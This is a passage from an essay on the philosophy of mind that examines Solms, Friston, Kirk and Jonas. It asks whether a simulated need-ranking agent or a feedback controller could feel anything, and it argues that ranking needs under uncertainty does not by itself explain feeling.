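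*Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (Solms, Grimbly and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of animals caught in a burning building to explain what feeling adds to homeostasis. Normal breathing no longer works because the air has too little oxygen and too much carbon dioxide. Animals with only reflexes would behave more and more randomly, and only those that happened to do the right thing would survive. An animal that could register whether each attempt was making things better or worse could change its behaviour in time. Solms and colleagues think this is the function of feeling and the basis of choice.

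A body has many needs and can't attend to them all at once. According to Solms and colleagues, people feel only the needs that currently have priority, while the body deals with the others automatically. Someone with a full bladder may notice it only at the end of a long lecture, when they can do something about it. So a need's priority depends both on how urgent it is and on whether the person has a chance to meet it.

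The body also has to keep its needs separate. Suppose that overheating and suffocation both stand at 8 out of 10, and the body tracks only the total, 16 out of 20. It could halve the total by cooling down and still suffocate. Solms and colleagues suggest that this difference in kind between needs may be the evolutionary basis of qualia. But tracking needs separately doesn't seem to be enough for qualia, because a hospital chart also records temperature and oxygen separately, and nobody thinks the chart feels the difference.

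A thermostat has at most one need, so it has nothing to rank, and it doesn't estimate how well its response is working. If someone leaves a window open in January, it keeps the heater on. On Solms's account, the thermostat resembles breathing during sleep and should feel nothing.

### A deterministic agent with three needs

Solms and colleagues are developing a computer program based on this account. The program controls an agent that "survives" in a simple simulated world by finding resources that meet three needs. The agent can't directly observe the state of its simulated body or surroundings. At each step it receives a limited set of signals, estimates their most likely cause and chooses an action. It follows standard plans for its less pressing needs. For the need it ranks highest, it keeps estimating how likely its plan is to succeed, and changes the plan when new signals don't match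 its predictions.

They wanted to agree on a test for feeling before anyone claimed that the agent had passed it. At a conference in Kathmandu in 2024, experts in an informal poll chose hedonic place preference as the most convincing test for non-human consciousness. In this test, a researcher gives an animal a drug such as cocaine in a particular place and sees whether it later spends more time there. Zebrafish do, and since cocaine doesn't meet any nutritional need, the natural explanation is that they liked the feeling.

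The agent's equivalent of cocaine is a signal that used to come with something it needed but no longer does. Solms and colleagues predict that the agent would keep returning to the signal until the unmet need became too great. They don't report having run the test.

Simple counting could produce the same behaviour. Suppose a signal has led to food on all of an agent's 20 visits, and the agent estimates the chance of food next time as (successes + 1)/(visits + 2). Its estimate is 21/22, or about 95%. After ten more visits without food, the estimate is still 21/32, or about 66%, so the agent will keep going back if its estimates for all other places are lower.

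Solms and colleagues don't claim that passing the test would prove the agent has feelings. A machine with a faulty sensor could pass too, because it would register the useless substance as food. They think the mechanism matters more than the behaviour, and conclude only that agents with the right mechanism "may plausibly be said to feel something". They add that the trick with the signal isn't essential. An agent of this kind might also feel something if it were merely pushed away from its preferred state and had to estimate its own condition.

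The program is deterministic, so it runs the same way every time. Solms and colleagues argue that the agent could still feel that it is choosing, because it has only uncertain estimates of its own condition and the effects of its actions. They say it would have no such feeling if it could see its own workings and the world perfectly. On their view, a fixed response rule is compatible with experience and even with a sense of free will.

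But their argument doesn't show that the agent's uncertainty would be felt. They say that a "zombie", an agent that acts without experience, would notice that the false signal brought no nutrition and would stop going there. That compares an agent that is uncertain about its needs with one that isn't. An agent with the same uncertain estimates but no feelings would go back just as often. Limited access to the world isn't enough for feeling either, since a thermostat also relies on its sensor, and a candle held nearby can make the reading wrong.

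### Consequences of actions not yet taken

The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed the mathematical theory that Solms uses. In *Am I Self-Conscious?* (Friston, 2018), he argues that anything that keeps returning to the same few states behaves as if it were avoiding surprise. "Surprise" here is Shannon's −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the system being in a given state. A living body is usually warm, so being very cold would be highly surprising in this sense.

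This applies to a virus and to evolution by natural selection, but Friston doesn't think that either is conscious. Both respond only to present conditions. He proposes that a conscious system also has a model of the future, which he calls "temporal thickness", and uses it to predict the results of different actions. It then chooses the action with the lowest *expected* surprise.

For example, suppose a system assigns a probability of 0.9 to being comfortable and 0.1 to being cold. As with the heater that was on 10% of the time, the likely state has a surprise of about 0.15 bits and the unlikely one about 3.32. If one plan gives an 80% chance of comfort, its expected surprise is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 3.32, or about 0.79 bits. A second plan with only a 50% chance has an expected surprise of about 1.74 bits, so the system chooses the first.

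The brainstem's breathing loop mostly corrects the current level of carbon dioxide in the blood. A diver in a flooded cave can also compare turning back with swimming on, even though she will do only one of them. A thermostat can't make this kind of comparison because it has no model of what the heater will do to the room. It only turns the heater on when the reading is low, so by Friston's test it isn't conscious.

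Friston's theory also avoids Maudlin's problem about alternatives that a system never uses. The diver never swims down the other passage, but her brain represents what would happen if she did. That representation is part of her brain's present activity, so it can affect her experience without her experience having to depend on idle machinery.

Friston's theory explains the diver's decision better than it explains her air hunger. *'Seeing the Dark'* connects the degree of consciousness with how far ahead a system plans. Just before she reaches air, the diver may be planning no further ahead than her next breath, but her air hunger is probably at its worst. Friston could reply that the degree of consciousness isn't the same as the strength of a feeling. Planning might then explain how much of the future a person is aware of, but we would still need another explanation for why suffocation hurts.

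### Information that acts on a decision

The philosopher Robert Kirk proposed a further condition in *Zombies and Consciousness* (2005). He distinguished pure reflex systems, in which an input triggers a response, from "deciders", which have goals, interpret information, assess their situation and choose between possible actions. Kirk thought a decider has conscious perception if incoming information is also "directly active", meaning that it acts immediately on the processes that assess and decide, whether or not the decider was looking for it.

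Someone may know all day that the shops close at six without this affecting anything they do until they recall it. Air hunger, by contrast, interrupts whatever they are doing and immediately changes what they want to do next. During quiet sleep, information about carbon dioxide normally just adjusts breathing. Similarly, the signal that controls the pupil narrows it without influencing any decision. Blindsight could be an intermediate case, if patients can use what their eyes detect only when someone asks them to guess.

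In a thermostat, the sensor's reading acts on the switch as directly as possible. But a thermostat is a pure reflex system and has nothing that assesses its situation, so Kirk's account implies that it has no experience.

Kirk's conditions are a more precise version of the idea that a sensation must reach the processes that plan and decide. They make it easier to explain why comparing a reading with a set point isn't enough. However, assessing a situation and choosing between actions can both be very simple. Kirk also accepted that an artificial system could in principle be conscious, so a defender of his account can't dismiss a machine that meets the conditions just because it is a machine.

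### A goal of its own

A thermostat also lacks a goal of its own, since the householder chooses the set point. In 1943 the mathematician Norbert Wiener and two colleagues argued that some machines guided by feedback have purposes. The philosopher Hans Jonas objected, in a 1953 critique of cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), that such a machine can *serve* a purpose without *having* one. A machine still exists when someone switches it off, but an organism has to stay active to exist. Jonas thought this need gives the organism a concern for what happens to it, which sensors and motors alone don't provide.

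Solms and colleagues say that their agent has goals of its own, because it moves towards its "own oblivion" if it misjudges its needs. They reply to the objection that they wrote those goals into the program by saying that evolution programmed people's needs too. This is a good answer to an objection about where the goals came from, but it doesn't answer Jonas, because if the simulated agent dies, the researchers can restart the program and get the same agent back.

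Jonas's condition may also be too easy to meet. Many older gas water heaters have a pilot flame that heats a sensor, which produces a weak electric current. The current holds open the valve that supplies the flame with gas. If the flame goes out, the valve closes and the flame can't restart by itself. This closed feedback loop exists only while it keeps going, but hardly anyone would say that the flame cares about staying alight. Jonas could answer that an organism also builds and repairs its own body. That is a real difference, but it doesn't explain why building and repairing a body should produce feeling.

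### A controller with everything added

The common objection to all these proposals is that an engineer could build each addition into a fairly simple controller. Such a controller might regulate the air in a classroom with a heater and a motor that opens and closes a window.

| Proposal | What the classroom controller would need |
|---|---|
| Morsella | One loop that opens the window to let out stale air and another that closes it to keep in heat, both using the same motor |
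| Solms | Separate limits for temperature, carbon dioxide and damp, and an estimate of how well the usual response to each is working |
| Friston | A model that predicts the next hour under several plans and picks the best one |
| Kirk | A process that assesses the room and chooses a plan, and readings that can interrupt it at any moment |
| Jonas | A battery that the controller must keep charged, or it will lose everything it has learned |

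A small, cheap computer could run all of this, and some parts might not need a designer. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (Wu and Xiao, 2026), two simple programs that had to cooperate could send each other only seven signals. The simulated environment sent each program's signal back to it, and each program learned on its own to detect when the returning signal differed from the one it had selected. Wu and Xiao suspend judgement on whether such programs experience anything.

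Supporters of these theories can say that the classroom controller is conscious, or that it meets their conditions only in a trivial way. If they say the second, they would have to explain what a less trivial version would include, as with the small network argument. Morsella could reply that he was describing how humans evolved, not what every conscious system needs. Morsella, Godwin and colleagues also say that their later theory doesn't address how neurons produce conscious states.

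A larger controller wouldn't answer the other half of the objection. The theories explain why a system deals with one need before another, or chooses one plan over the rest. They can explain why the controller opens the classroom window when carbon dioxide gets too high, even though the room is cold. But that explanation doesn't require the stale air to feel bad to the controller.

Chalmers asked why the brain's processing of information doesn't go on "in the dark", without any feeling. Solms replies that Chalmers was looking at the wrong processes. The brain can see and remember things unconsciously, so explaining vision or memory leaves open why they are ever conscious. But nobody can have a feeling that they don't feel, so Solms argues that if scientists could explain how feeling works, they would already have explained an experience.

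Solms is right that an unfelt feeling makes no sense, but this follows from what the word "feeling" means and doesn't show that a system that ranks its needs under uncertainty has any feelings. We could call the ranking process "affect" and say that affect is always felt, but the classroom controller ranks needs too, and renaming the process wouldn't settle whether the controller feels anything. Solms and colleagues accept that some affective functions need not involve consciousness.

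Experiments also suggest that something like affect can influence people without their feeling it. In 2005 Piotr Winkielman and colleagues reported that thirsty people poured and drank more of a drink after seeing happy faces than after seeing angry ones. The faces appeared too briefly to be noticed, and the participants reported no change in mood. Solms could say that an unconscious process, rather than a feeling, affected how much they drank. If so, a process that makes things more or less attractive can occur without feeling, and he has to explain why the more complicated process in his own theory can't.

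Solms and colleagues have a better argument, which is that pleasure and pain seem to fit their effects on behavior. Someone whose experiences of red and green had always been swapped might behave just like everyone else, but Solms and colleagues say that someone whose pleasure and pain were swapped would make choices that soon killed them. James made a similar point when he asked why burns don't feel delightful. This is a good reason to think that feelings affect what people do, and that a theory of feeling should start with those effects. However, Solms and colleagues concede in a footnote that the argument shows only that *if* an affective state is conscious, there are limits on what it can feel like.

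Researchers could test Solms's account in people by studying air hunger. They could look for the brain activity that ranks the need for air above other needs and changes a person's plans when breathing fails. If that activity sometimes occurred in people who were awake and able to report their feelings but felt no air hunger, ranking needs would not be enough for feeling. If it never occurred in such people, Solms would have good evidence that ranking and feeling go together in human brains, though the classroom controller might still rank its needs and feel nothing.
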